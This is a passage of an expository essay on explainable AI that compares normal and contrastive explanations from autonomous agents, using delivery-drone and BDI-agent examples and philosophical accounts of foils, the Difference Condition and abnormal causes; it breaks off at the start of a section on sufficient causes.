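# Normal and contrastive explanations: when an agent should report its state as usual and when it should contrast it with what was expected

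## Two ways an agent can explain itself

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue goals, such as a delivery drone or a household robot. Designers often have these agents produce short messages about their behaviour so that the people around them can follow what they are doing. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, studies what those messages should contain. A normal explanation is a short statement of what the agent is doing next, sometimes with its reason. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent did one thing rather than another.

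Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, illustrate the difference with a drone. Drone 1 is flying to package 1 in order to deliver it. On the way it learns that another drone has already made the delivery, so it gives up the trip and turns towards package 2. The person watching could get either of two messages:

- Drone 1 is moving to package 2.
- Drone 1 is moving to package 2 instead of package 1, because another drone has delivered package 1.

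The short message is true, and it is enough for following the drone on a map. But an operator who saw the same drone heading for package 1 a minute ago can't tell from it whether the drone has developed a fault, whether package 1 is missing, or whether somebody still needs to collect it. From the longer message, the operator learns that the plan changed, which package the drone gave up, and that package 1 needs no further attention. That is enough for an operator who only wondered about the sudden turn, but one looking for a scheduling fault would want details the message leaves out, such as which drone made the delivery and why two drones were ever after the same package.

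An explanation can give a reason without being contrastive. For example, a drone might report that it is moving to a charging station because its battery is low. Mualla and colleagues count this message as normal because it mentions no alternative.

The operator in the scenario can only watch. The drones allocate the packages among themselves according to distance, battery and current load, and one person may have to keep track of ten drones. The busiest simulation has ten drones, 27 packages and nine abnormal situations in 95 seconds. At that pace, every extra clause in an explanation takes up time and attention the operator has little of.

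### Why agents explain themselves

When people get no explanation of what a robot is doing, they make one up, and it may be wrong. Mualla and colleagues give this as a main reason for building explanations into agents, along with the worry that users who misread a system will be less willing to accept it.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, measured how inaccurate people's own accounts of a robot can be. Their robot was a small tracked vehicle that searched a pen for humans. When its heat sensor detected something warm, it moved about and flashed coloured lights to get the person to move, which confirmed the reading. It also avoided obstacles and sometimes shut down to save its battery. In one experiment 45 people watched a video of the robot, and in another 55 people watched it live at a science centre in Bristol. About half the people in each experiment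 also saw a diagram of the robot's priorities, with the active one lit up. The researchers then asked what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing, and scored the answers out of 6. People who saw only the robot averaged 1.86 on video and 1.89 live. Those who also saw the diagram averaged 3.39 on video and 3.52 live.

Some of the wrong answers were inventive. One viewer thought the robot might be about to throw something into a bucket that happened to be there, and another wondered whether it was working out how to complete an abstract picture. Both had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The published accounts disagree about which group these viewers were in. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), the report on the video experiment, places them among those who had the diagram, while a popular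 account in The Conversation places them among those who did not. If the 2016 report is right, seeing the robot's inner workings was not enough to stop people inventing purposes for it.

A less colourful number from the video experiment seems to me more important for the design of explanations.

Of the viewers without the diagram, 68 per cent said they understood the robot's objective, although their average score was below 2 out of 6. People who have guessed at something they don't know may not realise that they don't know it, and then they will not ask. This is a reason for agents to volunteer explanations, but it does not yet show that those explanations should be contrastive, because the diagram did not contrast the robot's behaviour with anything.

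People may also have to guess the reason for much simpler behaviour. In *For You, Not for Everyone*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2026) had a robot language tutor look round the room for a bystander, turn its display away from that person and only then show the learner critical feedback. They point out that a learner may notice such a movement without connecting it to the bystander, or may connect the two without realising that the purpose is privacy.

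An explanation can be just as necessary when the robot is doing everything right. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose user asks it to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, so the user expects it to start there. Instead it goes to the dishwasher and opens the door, because it cannot do so while holding cups. A user who does not know this cannot tell whether the robot is following a sensible plan or malfunctioning.

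### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A drone can report its reason only if its program stores that reason in a form it can turn into words. Mualla and colleagues do this by building each drone as a BDI agent, which has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do, and it first appeared in a project at the Stanford Research Institute in the mid-1980s.

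A belief is information the agent holds about its surroundings, for instance that package 1 is waiting at a certain address. It is called a belief rather than knowledge because it may be out of date or false. A desire is a state of affairs that the agent may want to bring about, such as package 1 delivered, package 2 delivered or a full battery. Desires can conflict, and the agent need not act on any of them. An intention is a state of affairs that the agent has committed to bringing about. Intentions have to be compatible. For example, a drone that can carry one package at a time may desire to deliver both, but it cannot intend to fetch both at once.

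Drone 1 initially believes that package 1 is waiting and intends to deliver it. When it learns that another drone has delivered package 1, it updates that belief, drops the now pointless intention and adopts the intention to deliver package 2. The contrastive message consists of the new intention (moving to package 2), the old one (instead of package 1) and the belief that led to the change (another drone has delivered it). The normal message contains only the new intention.

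Another advantage of this vocabulary is that people already use it for robots. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK to write the explanations they would expect from a household robot for various chores. Most of the 1,800 explanations referred to mental capacities, chiefly perceiving, wanting and knowing. The share was 74 per cent for the most human-looking robot and 64 per cent for one rated below 10 out of 100 for human likeness.

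Only two of the 1,800 explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative action. Participants saw each chore as a bare statement, with no earlier plan from which the robot had departed, so they had little to contrast it with. The result fits the idea that a plain reason is enough for routine work, but it doesn't show what people want when a drone suddenly turns round.

### The goal-plan tree

An agent's beliefs and intentions describe its state at a given moment. One has to look at its plans to see what else it could have done. Researchers usually draw these plans as a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the agent's goals, the alternative ways to reach each goal, and the actions that make up each alternative.

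Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses a tree for fetching coffee that first served as the running example of Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?* Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has a free machine that makes something coffee-like but needs a staff card. Jo's colleague Ann has a machine in her office that makes nice coffee from pods. A shop a few buildings away sells good coffee. In outline the tree looks like this, with the condition for each option in square brackets:

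```
Get coffee (choose one)
|
|-- Kitchen coffee [a staff card is available] (in order)
|     |-- get a staff card (choose one)
|     |     |-- use own card [has one]
|     |     |-- borrow a card [a colleague is available]
|     |-- go to the kitchen
|     |-- get coffee
|
|-- Office coffee [Ann is in her office] (in order)
|     |-- go to the office
|     |-- get a pod
|     |-- get coffee
|
|-- Shop coffee [has money] (in order)
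      |-- go to the shop
      |-- pay
      |-- get coffee
```

An agent works through the tree from the top. Where the tree has "choose one", the agent takes an option whose conditions it believes currently hold. If several options qualify, it chooses according to preferences. Jo cares most about quality, then about saving money, then about a short walk. Where the tree has "in order", the agent carries out every step in turn. Single actions also have requirements and effects. For example, getting coffee in the kitchen requires having a card and being in the kitchen, and going to the kitchen meets the second requirement.

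Plans can also fail halfway. Suppose Jo sets off for Ann's office, but by the time he arrives Ann has left for a meeting. The office plan fails, so Jo goes back up the tree to the last "choose one" and picks another option still open, the shop. A colleague who saw him walk to Ann's door and then leave the building would be about as puzzled as the drone operator. The tree can explain the change because it includes the options Jo did not take and their conditions. Jo went to the shop instead of the office because the office branch required Ann to be in, and she was out.

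### Why BDI agents are convenient to explain

A BDI agent uses its beliefs, goals and plans to decide what to do, and a program can log them as they change. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* shows part of such a log for a household robot whose owner has asked for a beer. The early entries include the goal that the owner should have a beer, the plan the robot selected and its move towards the fridge. Some cycles later, at the fridge, the robot loses the belief that beer is available there, selects a different plan and orders five beers. Anyone who wants to know why it ordered beer instead of fetching one can find the lost belief in the log. Davies and Esfandiari contrast this with opaque learned policies, where training produces a rule for choosing actions but no list of named reasons to look up.

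The log also makes it easier to keep explanations faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the behaviour. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue in *AgentSpeaX* that an explanation should come from the record of what the agent did during the run, not from the plans as the programmer wrote them. They also warn that faithfulness may be harder to maintain in some newer BDI agents, which use large language models to generate plans. This makes the agents more adaptable, but the plans lack a stable structure that an explainer can trace.

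An agent can report its reasons faithfully even when those reasons rest on false information. If the other drone reported a delivery it never made, drone 1 will give its real reason for turning away, and the operator will wrongly conclude that package 1 has arrived. A log also has to be turned into an explanation. A developer may be happy with a list of events and plan numbers, but the operator needs a sentence about packages, so something has to select the two or three log entries that belong in it.

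### A rule for choosing between them

Mualla and colleagues propose that an agent give normal explanations in normal situations and contrastive explanations in abnormal ones. They aim to balance simplicity (requiring little of the listener's attention) with adequacy (including everything the listener needs to understand the situation).

The proposal raises three questions. The first is what counts as abnormal. A drone can compare its new beliefs and intentions with its old ones, but that test would miss the kitchen robot, which surprised its user without changing its plan. The second is how the agent finds the right contrast. The drone could easily choose package 1, which it had just abandoned, but Jo's tree has two unused branches, and a listener might have had either in mind, or neither. The third is whether the contrast helps. It more than doubles the length of the drone's message, and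 an operator watching ten drones might prefer the shorter version.

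## What a contrastive explanation is

An operator who sees drone 1 turn towards package 2 has in mind both what the drone is doing and what they expected it to do. Philosophers call what happened the fact, and the alternative that did not happen the foil. In the drone's longer message, the fact is that drone 1 is moving to package 2, and the foil is that it is moving to package 1.

The same fact can have several foils, and each may need a different explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why there was a famine that year rather than in other years. It can't explain why there was a famine in India rather than in another country that suffered the same drought, but the Indian government's failure to store enough food might. Both the drought and the lack of stored food caused the famine, and which one explains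 it depends on the foil.

### The unspoken "rather than"

People seldom state the foil, which makes it easy to answer the wrong question. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells a story in which a priest asks the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

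Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a general theory around this ambiguity. On his view, an explanation answers a why-question, and three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic, P, is the statement they want explained. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation, R, specifies what sort of reason they want. A why-question is then the triple ⟨P, X, R⟩.

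Suppose the operator asks why drone 1 is moving to package 2. The topic is clear, but the contrast class could be any of these:

- Drone 1 moving to package 2, or to package 1. The answer is that another drone has delivered package 1.
- Drone 1 moving to package 2, or drone 4 moving to it. The answer may be that drone 1 was closer.
- Drone 1 moving to package 2, or staying where it is. The answer may be that it still has deliveries to make and enough charge to make them.

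The answer also depends on the relevance relation. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If they want the events that led to it, he can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him. If they want his motive, he has none, because he got up out of habit. A drone could answer with the radio message it received or with the goal it is pursuing, and an operator may care about only one of these.

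A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that some reason of the right sort exists. Suppose drone 3 gave up package 1, but the operator mixes up the two drones and asks why drone 1 did. The drone should correct the question instead of looking for a reason.

Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its rivals, which is different from making the topic likely. In his example, ten possible outcomes each start with a probability of 9.9 per cent. New information lowers the first to 9 per cent and the other nine to a small fraction of one per cent. Although this information makes the first outcome slightly less likely, it is a good answer to why that outcome occurred rather than one of the others.

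The psychologist Denis Hilton brought the idea into research on everyday explanation in 1990, claiming that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Hilton (1991) applies it to the American decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The war between the two countries was a necessary condition for that decision, but it doesn't explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than taking another course during the same war, because both scenarios include the war. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 social science publications, urged AI researchers to adopt the same view.

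It is harder to settle whether every why-question has a foil. Gijsbers imagines someone who sees a green flame and asks why it is there, but refuses to say whether the puzzle is the colour or the flame itself. One can always add "rather than there being no green flame", but the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben calls that kind of addition a tedious pleonasm, since it rules nothing out. Gijsbers concludes that this person is asking for every factor that made a difference, which hardly anybody wants in daily life. So the claim that every why-question has a foil holds well enough for drone operators, even if it fails in unusual cases like this one.

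People may not notice that a "why" question is ambiguous. *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, a 2020 conference paper, reports that people have strong expectations about which question a "why" stands for, and that these expectations vary by domain. An operator may therefore feel no need to mention the foil, and the agent will have to guess it.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

Lipton proposed the Difference Condition in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) as a test of which causes belong in the answer once the foil is known. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q, meaning the events that led to Q not happening.

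In his standard example, Smith contracted paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. To find out why Smith rather than Jones became ill, one takes a cause of Smith's illness, his syphilis, and looks for a counterpart in Jones's history. If Jones never had syphilis, there is no counterpart, so Smith's syphilis explains the contrast. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but does not explain the contrast, so the explanation must be some other difference between them.

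The drone's turn also has several causes. It has enough charge to fly, its program commits it to delivering packages, and package 2 is still waiting for collection. The charge and the program would also have supported a trip to package 1, so they don't explain why the drone went to package 2 instead. The third cause has no counterpart for package 1, which is no longer waiting because another drone has delivered it. The drone's message mentions only this missing counterpart ("because another drone has delivered package 1"), so the operator has to assume that package 2 still needs a drone.

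This application depends on pairing the two packages, and Lipton admits that he has no principled definition of a "corresponding" event. He also describes a kind of case where the test seems not to apply, such as when a particle passes through a field and swerves instead of continuing in a straight line. The field clearly made the difference, but there was only one particle and one flight, so there is no second history from which the field could be absent.

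The drone is arguably more like the particle than like Smith and Jones. It changed course when it received news of the other delivery. The operator wants to compare this flight with the one the drone would have made without that news, but only the first flight happened.

### Whether a contrast is only "P and not Q"

Some philosophers think that contrasts need no special theory. In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, Temple (1988) argued that the contrastive reading of a why-question and the ordinary reading, which concerns a single proposition, are equivalent when properly understood. On this view, "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", and one answers it by explaining why P happened and why Q did not. Often, explaining why P happened seems to explain why Q did not. A drone can't fly to two places at once, so whatever explains its flight to package 2 also explains why it isn't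 flying to package 1.

Lipton objects that this shortcut does not work for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It also fails when the alternatives do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs especially well. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he beat Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. If explaining Johnson's victory were enough to explain why each rival lost, the same explanation would work for both.

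In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis also separates plain why-questions from contrastive ones. He holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. A contrastive question asks for the part of that history that would have been absent had the alternative happened instead, and Lewis does not reduce the contrast to "P and not Q". In his example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains also caused the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of visiting Oxford, so it does not explain the choice.

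Lipton objects by supposing that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. Monash's invitation still passes Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains why he chose Monash over Oxford. The Difference Condition correctly rules out this explanation, because Oxford's invitation is now the corresponding event. A drone that followed Lewis's rule could make the same mistake by reporting that it chose package 2 because package 2 was waiting, when both packages were waiting.

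Lewis's point about chance, however, matters for agents. Suppose packages 2 and 3 are equally suitable and the drone picks package 2 at random. It can explain why it is flying to package 2, since the package was waiting and within range. But it has no reason for choosing package 2 over package 3, because nothing in its history favoured either one. It should say that the choice was random, since inventing a difference between the packages would make its explanation unfaithful.

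In Lewis's case one can explain the fact but not the contrast. Lipton's main argument against the "P and not Q" reading uses the reverse case. He went to see *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. This would be impossible if explaining the contrast required explaining the fact, as the "P and not Q" reading implies.

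The philosopher John Carroll objected that the preference does explain the trip to see *Jumpers*. Gijsbers tests that answer with a more extreme preference. You see someone repeatedly sticking a knife into their hand and ask why. They reply that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more. This may explain why they chose the knife over the fire, but nobody would think it explains why they are stabbing themselves. A preference only ranks options, and a person can dislike all of them.

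The drone's message passes the same test. The other drone's delivery explains why drone 1 is going to package 2 instead of package 1. In a simulation with 27 packages, it doesn't explain why drone 1 chose package 2 from all those still waiting. The operator would need to know about distances, loads and the other drones' plans to understand that choice. The message would be true but not useful to an operator who had expected the drone to go to package 3 next.

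Lipton's reply therefore seems to succeed against the simple version of "P and not Q", but it leaves open a more careful version, which Gijsbers takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On that version, explaining why P happened rather than Q means explaining why P happened *given that one of the two did*. Lipton's taste in plays is enough to explain why he saw *Jumpers* if we assume that he saw one play or the other. Likewise, the other delivery is enough if we assume that drone 1 was going to one of two packages.

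Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full one. The full explanation contains everything that made a difference to the fact, and the foil picks out the factors that made a difference between that fact and one alternative. This account fits both Lipton's examples and the drone, and it leaves the two camps disagreeing about little more than the word "explanation".

Even a contrastive question can leave many causes to choose from. Gijsbers imagines seeing his colleague Peter fall past the office window and asking why Peter is falling (the fact) rather than safely inside (the foil). Peter jumped from the roof, he was suicidal, he had not seen a psychiatrist, and he distrusted doctors because they once amputated the wrong leg. There were also no angels to catch him. All of these made a difference between the fact and the foil. The foil narrows the list, but people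 still have to choose the one or two causes worth mentioning, and they do so partly by how abnormal each cause is.

### Miller's definition

Miller used structural causal models to turn the Difference Condition into a definition that a program could use. A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations that determine some variables from others. Setting a variable to a different value and working through the equations again shows what would have happened.

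A small model of the drone needs three variables. D is the status of package 1, which is either *waiting* or *delivered by another drone*. B is the battery, which is either *sufficient* or *low*. T is the drone's target, and its equation works like this:

- if B is low, T is the charging station;
- if B is sufficient and D is waiting, T is package 1;
- if B is sufficient and D is delivered, T is package 2.

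In the actual situation, the battery is sufficient and another drone has delivered package 1, so the target is package 2. Both conditions are causes, since changing either would change the target.

Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of different values for the same variable or group of variables. The first value holds in the actual situation and is at least part of a cause of the fact. The second does not hold, but in some hypothetical version of the situation it would be at least part of a cause of the foil. If the foil is package 1, the contrastive cause is ⟨D = delivered, D = waiting⟩. The battery is excluded because it has the same value in both cases. If the operator had expected the drone to recharge, the contrastive cause would instead be ⟨B = sufficient, B = low⟩, and the other drone's delivery would be irrelevant.

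The definition also handles the swerving particle. The model supplies the second flight, so we don't need to find one in the real world. But the explanation is then only as accurate as the model. If the equations wrongly describe what the drone would have done with package 1 still waiting, the contrast will be wrong too, even if the record of what happened is perfect.

Miller gives a separate definition for contrasts between two events that both occurred. An operator might ask why drone 1 abandoned its package while drone 4 continued toward its own. Drone 4's actual flight takes the place of the foil, and the explanation pairs a value from each situation: drone 1's package had already reached its customer, and drone 4's had not. The program can take both values from records without constructing a hypothetical alternative.

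Philosophers disagree about how closely these two kinds of contrast are related. Lipton thinks that asking about Smith and Jones is usually an indirect way of asking about Smith alone, with Jones showing how Smith's life might have gone. Gijsbers thinks comparing separate individuals is very different from comparing alternatives for one individual, and sets the former aside. The distinction matters to someone looking for a fault. If two drones received the same information and only one turned back, the operator knows to look for a difference between the drones. Comparing drone 1 with its own earlier plan might never reveal that difference.

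### Normal, contrastive, counterfactual and full explanations

The drone could describe its turn in at least four ways:

| Kind | Example | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drone 1 is moving to package 2. | 7 |
| Contrastive | Drone 1 is moving to package 2 instead of package 1, because another drone has delivered package 1. | 18 |
| Counterfactual | If no other drone had delivered package 1, drone 1 would still be moving to it. | 16 |
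| Full | Drone 1 is moving to package 2 because another drone has delivered package 1, package 2 is the nearest one still waiting, the battery holds enough charge for the trip, the drone is carrying nothing, and no other drone has claimed package 2. | 43 |

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if the circumstances had been different. It is easy to confuse with a contrastive explanation because the same causal model can produce both. In the table, both messages use the pair ⟨delivered, waiting⟩. The contrastive message reports the actual value, while the counterfactual message describes what would have followed from the other value.

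A counterfactual can describe any change and any outcome, so it doesn't always address the foil, as a contrastive explanation must. For example, the counterfactual "if drone 1's battery were low, it would be heading for the charging station" is true, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to know why the drone turned away from package 1.

Lipton thinks a foil is useful because counterfactual questions are so vague without one. If the drone had not gone to package 2, the reason might have been a flat battery, a broken motor or a different customer. Naming package 1 as the foil reduces the possibilities by specifying what the drone would have done instead, and by holding fixed whatever the two courses of events have in common, including things the operator doesn't know about.

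A full explanation does not single out a foil. In philosophy, it would contain an event's entire causal history, which nobody could give. In Lewis's example of a car crash, that history includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and even the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. An agent such as a drone can explain its choice in full more easily, because it need only list the factors its program took into account. But even a full explanation may not help someone diagnose a fault. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of those might stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*.

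So a contrastive explanation is usually longer than a normal one and shorter than a full one. Mualla and colleagues are comparing it with a normal message when they treat contrast as an extra demand on the operator's attention. Philosophers who recommend contrast because it is simpler are comparing it with a complete account of the causes, which, as Miller points out, people rarely expect. Both claims can be true, but evidence that people prefer a contrastive explanation to a full one doesn't show that they would prefer it to a normal one such as "Drone 1 is moving to package 2."

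Normal explanations are usually the shortest, followed by contrastive and then full ones, but the differences can be small or absent. A normal explanation that includes a reason can be as long as a short contrastive one. Lipton notes that a fact and its foil seldom differ in only one respect, so a contrastive explanation that lists every difference may be almost as long as the full one.

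## What makes a situation abnormal

Under Mualla and colleagues' rule, the agent adds a contrast only when the situation is abnormal. But abnormality plays two roles in explanation. An abnormal event prompts people to ask why it happened, and people tend to pick an abnormal cause as the answer.

The operator did not expect the drone's turn towards package 2, and the cause of the turn was also unusual, since two drones do not normally go after the same package. In other cases only one of the two is abnormal. Suppose drone 1 flies a wide arc to its customer because drones always keep clear of a hospital's helicopter pad. An operator on their first day will want to know why it isn't flying straight, but the cause is a routine that applies to every flight, so an agent that searched its log for something unusual would find nothing to report.

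The reverse case, a normal event with an abnormal cause, is more worrying. Drone 1 usually goes to the charging station at noon. Today it has a fresh battery and would have skipped the stop, but one of its motors is overheating, so it goes to the station anyway. The operator sees what they expected and has no reason to ask why. An agent that looks only at the event will report that drone 1 is moving to the charging station, without mentioning the motor. A designer who adopts Mualla and colleagues' rule therefore has to decide whether an abnormal cause is enough to make a situation abnormal.

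### How people choose one cause among many

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that when people choose a single cause for an event, they pick the condition that differs from the normal case. Philosophers had long regarded this choice as arbitrary. John Stuart Mill called it capricious and held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that produced the event. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) illustrates Hart and Honoré's view with a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. But trains normally run at that speed and with that load without crashing. Only the bent rail is abnormal, so people call it the cause and treat the other conditions as background.

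Hilton and Slugoski (1986) turned this into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model, in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*. The cause people name must meet two requirements: the event would not have happened without it, and it is absent from the normal case. The second requirement resembles Lipton's Difference Condition, with the normal case as the foil.

Their rivals thought that people find causes as a statistician would, by checking what varies along with the event. To test this, Hilton and Slugoski gave participants an event and three facts about it, then asked what had caused it. Two of the events had the same pattern of facts:

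| | Sally buys something in a supermarket | Ralph trips over Linda while dancing |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Almost all buy something there | Almost all trip over Linda |
| The same person elsewhere | Sally buys something in almost every other supermarket | Ralph trips over almost every other partner |
| The past | Sally has almost always bought something there | Ralph has almost always tripped over Linda |
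| Participants' answer | Nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion | Something special about Ralph and about Linda |

Someone who used only these facts would have to give the same kind of answer both times. Hilton attributes the difference to a fourth fact, which participants supplied from their own experience. Most people buy something in most supermarkets, so Sally is like everybody else, but people trip over their dancing partners only sometimes, so Ralph and Linda both stand out as clumsy. A drone's log also lacks this kind of background fact. It may show that drone 1 slows down over the river on every flight, but that points to a fault in drone 1 only if other drones do not slow down there.

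The best-known illustration of the model is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. In Miller's version, faulty seals are a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch but most shuttles do not have faulty seals. Miller credits the example to Hilton and Slugoski, but their paper is dated January 1986, the month of the accident, so the example more likely comes from Hilton's later work.

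Hilton's discussion shows that a good explanation depends on what one takes as the normal case. Suppose someone asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on its earlier ones. The seals are no longer a good answer, because they were a weakness on those launches too. The difference was the cold weather, which made the rubber seals less flexible. Engineers would still have good reason to redesign the seals.

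New information about what is normal can make a cause less worth mentioning without casting doubt on it. In one of Hilton's experiments, participants read that a hammer struck a watch and the watch broke. Some also learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test. These participants found "the hammer hit it" less informative and less relevant than the others did, but their belief that the blow had broken the watch did not significantly change. If watches normally survive the test, the cause worth mentioning is a fault in the glass. Similarly, an agent could correctly identify every cause of its behaviour but report one that the operator takes for granted.

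However, the preference for abnormal causes depends on the question. Hilton cites work by Igor Gavanski and Gary Wells in which people explaining a normal state of affairs focused on normal conditions. The routine reason should therefore satisfy a new operator who asks about the detour round the hospital.

### Unusual events and broken rules

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, distinguish two senses of abnormal. Something can depart from a statistical norm, which describes what usually happens, or from a prescriptive norm, which sets out what ought to happen. A bent rail departs from both, since it is unusual and is not how a rail is supposed to be. Prescriptive norms include moral rules, laws, office policies and norms of proper functioning, such as how an engine is supposed to work. *Absence and Abnormality* adds local customs, with the example of a man who shocks people by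 not wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue.

An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser shows that a broken rule can matter even when nothing unusual has happened. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite her reminders. An assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later she has no pen to write down an important message. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the strongest agreement. Ratings averaged 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the statement that the assistant caused it.

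The professor and the assistant each took a pen, the desk ran out only because both did, and both groups took pens regularly. The main difference was that only assistants were allowed to. In a later version where professors were also allowed to take pens, participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe that result in *Normality and actual causal strength*, along with a more direct test by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby in which the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors were not allowed to but always did. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause, so the rule affected their judgments more than how often each group took pens.

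These participants may have been saying whom they blamed. Hitchcock and Knobe tested this in a study of 3,422 participants, using stories in which nobody was to blame for the outcome. In one story, a patient recovers after a pharmacist and a doctor both approve a drug, although hospital policy forbids the doctor to approve it. Participants rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at once, although only the black one is supposed to. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 and the black one 2.7. The machine story is better evidence because people don't blame wires. In the drug story, even the doctor's score was just below the midpoint of the scale, so participants rejected both causal claims, but rejected the one about the doctor less firmly.

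Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit of picking out abnormal factors as causes is useful because it directs people to what they should change. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The writers could have avoided the rejection by removing the word or by getting a different reviewer. Only getting a different reviewer would help with other papers, and people think of that strategy when they call the reviewer's bizarre views the cause. Similarly, an operator who learns that a drone turned back because of a loose propeller knows what to repair.

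They also suggest that people combine both kinds of norm into a single judgment of how normal something is. An agent should probably judge the two separately. If drone 1 flies too low over a park every afternoon, a program that has only learned frequencies will classify those flights as normal, and may classify the first flight at the correct height as abnormal.

### Ranking possible worlds

To use these ideas, a program needs a way to represent normality. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds normality to structural causal models, the variables and equations that Miller used to define contrastive causes.

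They argue that the equations are not enough, because two situations can share the same equations while people judge their causes differently. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. It seems reasonable to call both events causes. Now suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim would survive if there was no poison or there was an antidote, just as the forest would burn if there was lightning or a match. Yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

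Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A world here is just one assignment of values to the variables in the model. The drone model from the previous section has a variable for package 1, one for the battery and one for the target. If a waiting package is more normal than one that another drone has delivered, and a sufficient battery is more normal than a low one, the worlds rank like this:

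| Package 1 | Battery | Drone's target | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Sufficient | Package 1 | Highest |
| Delivered by another drone | Sufficient | Package 2 (what happened) | Middle |
| Waiting | Low | Charging station | Middle |
| Delivered by another drone | Low | Charging station | Lowest |

Each of the two middle worlds is abnormal in a different respect. Halpern and Hitchcock allow such worlds to be incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal than the other, and they are not equally normal either.

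A factor counts as a cause only if changing its value in the equations changes the outcome and leads to a world at least as normal as the actual one. Changing package 1 from delivered to waiting sends the drone to package 1 and leads to the most normal world, so the other drone's delivery counts as a cause. Changing the battery from sufficient to low also alters the target, but it leads to the least normal world, so the sufficient battery does not count, much as oxygen does not in the Challenger example. The antidote does not count either, because it would make a difference only in a world where somebody poisons coffee. Causation also comes in degrees, since the best of several causes is the one whose alternative is most normal.

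With this ranking, the program finds the same cause as Miller's definition did with package 1 as the foil, but nobody has to state a foil because the normal world serves as the default.

People who agree about what happened can still disagree about its cause if they have different views of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is on holiday. The flowers would have lived if her neighbour had watered them. Whether the neighbour's failure to water them is a cause may depend on whether one thinks neighbours are supposed to water each other's flowers.

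To the objection that this makes causation a matter of opinion, Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations remain objective and only the practice of singling out causes after the fact depends on norms. People can also criticise a ranking and give reasons for a better one. This seems a good answer to the philosophical worry, but a drone's designer still has a practical problem. The equations do not determine the ranking, so somebody has to supply it, and Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which norms it should reflect.

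Their theory does not always match what people say, either. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that the theory gives the wrong results for several variations on a simple scenario, and proposes to fix it by accounting for whom people hold responsible.

### When either cause would have been enough

In the examples of the pens, the wires and the signatures, the outcome needed both causes. Icard and colleagues found that the preference for abnormal causes reverses when either cause alone would have been enough.

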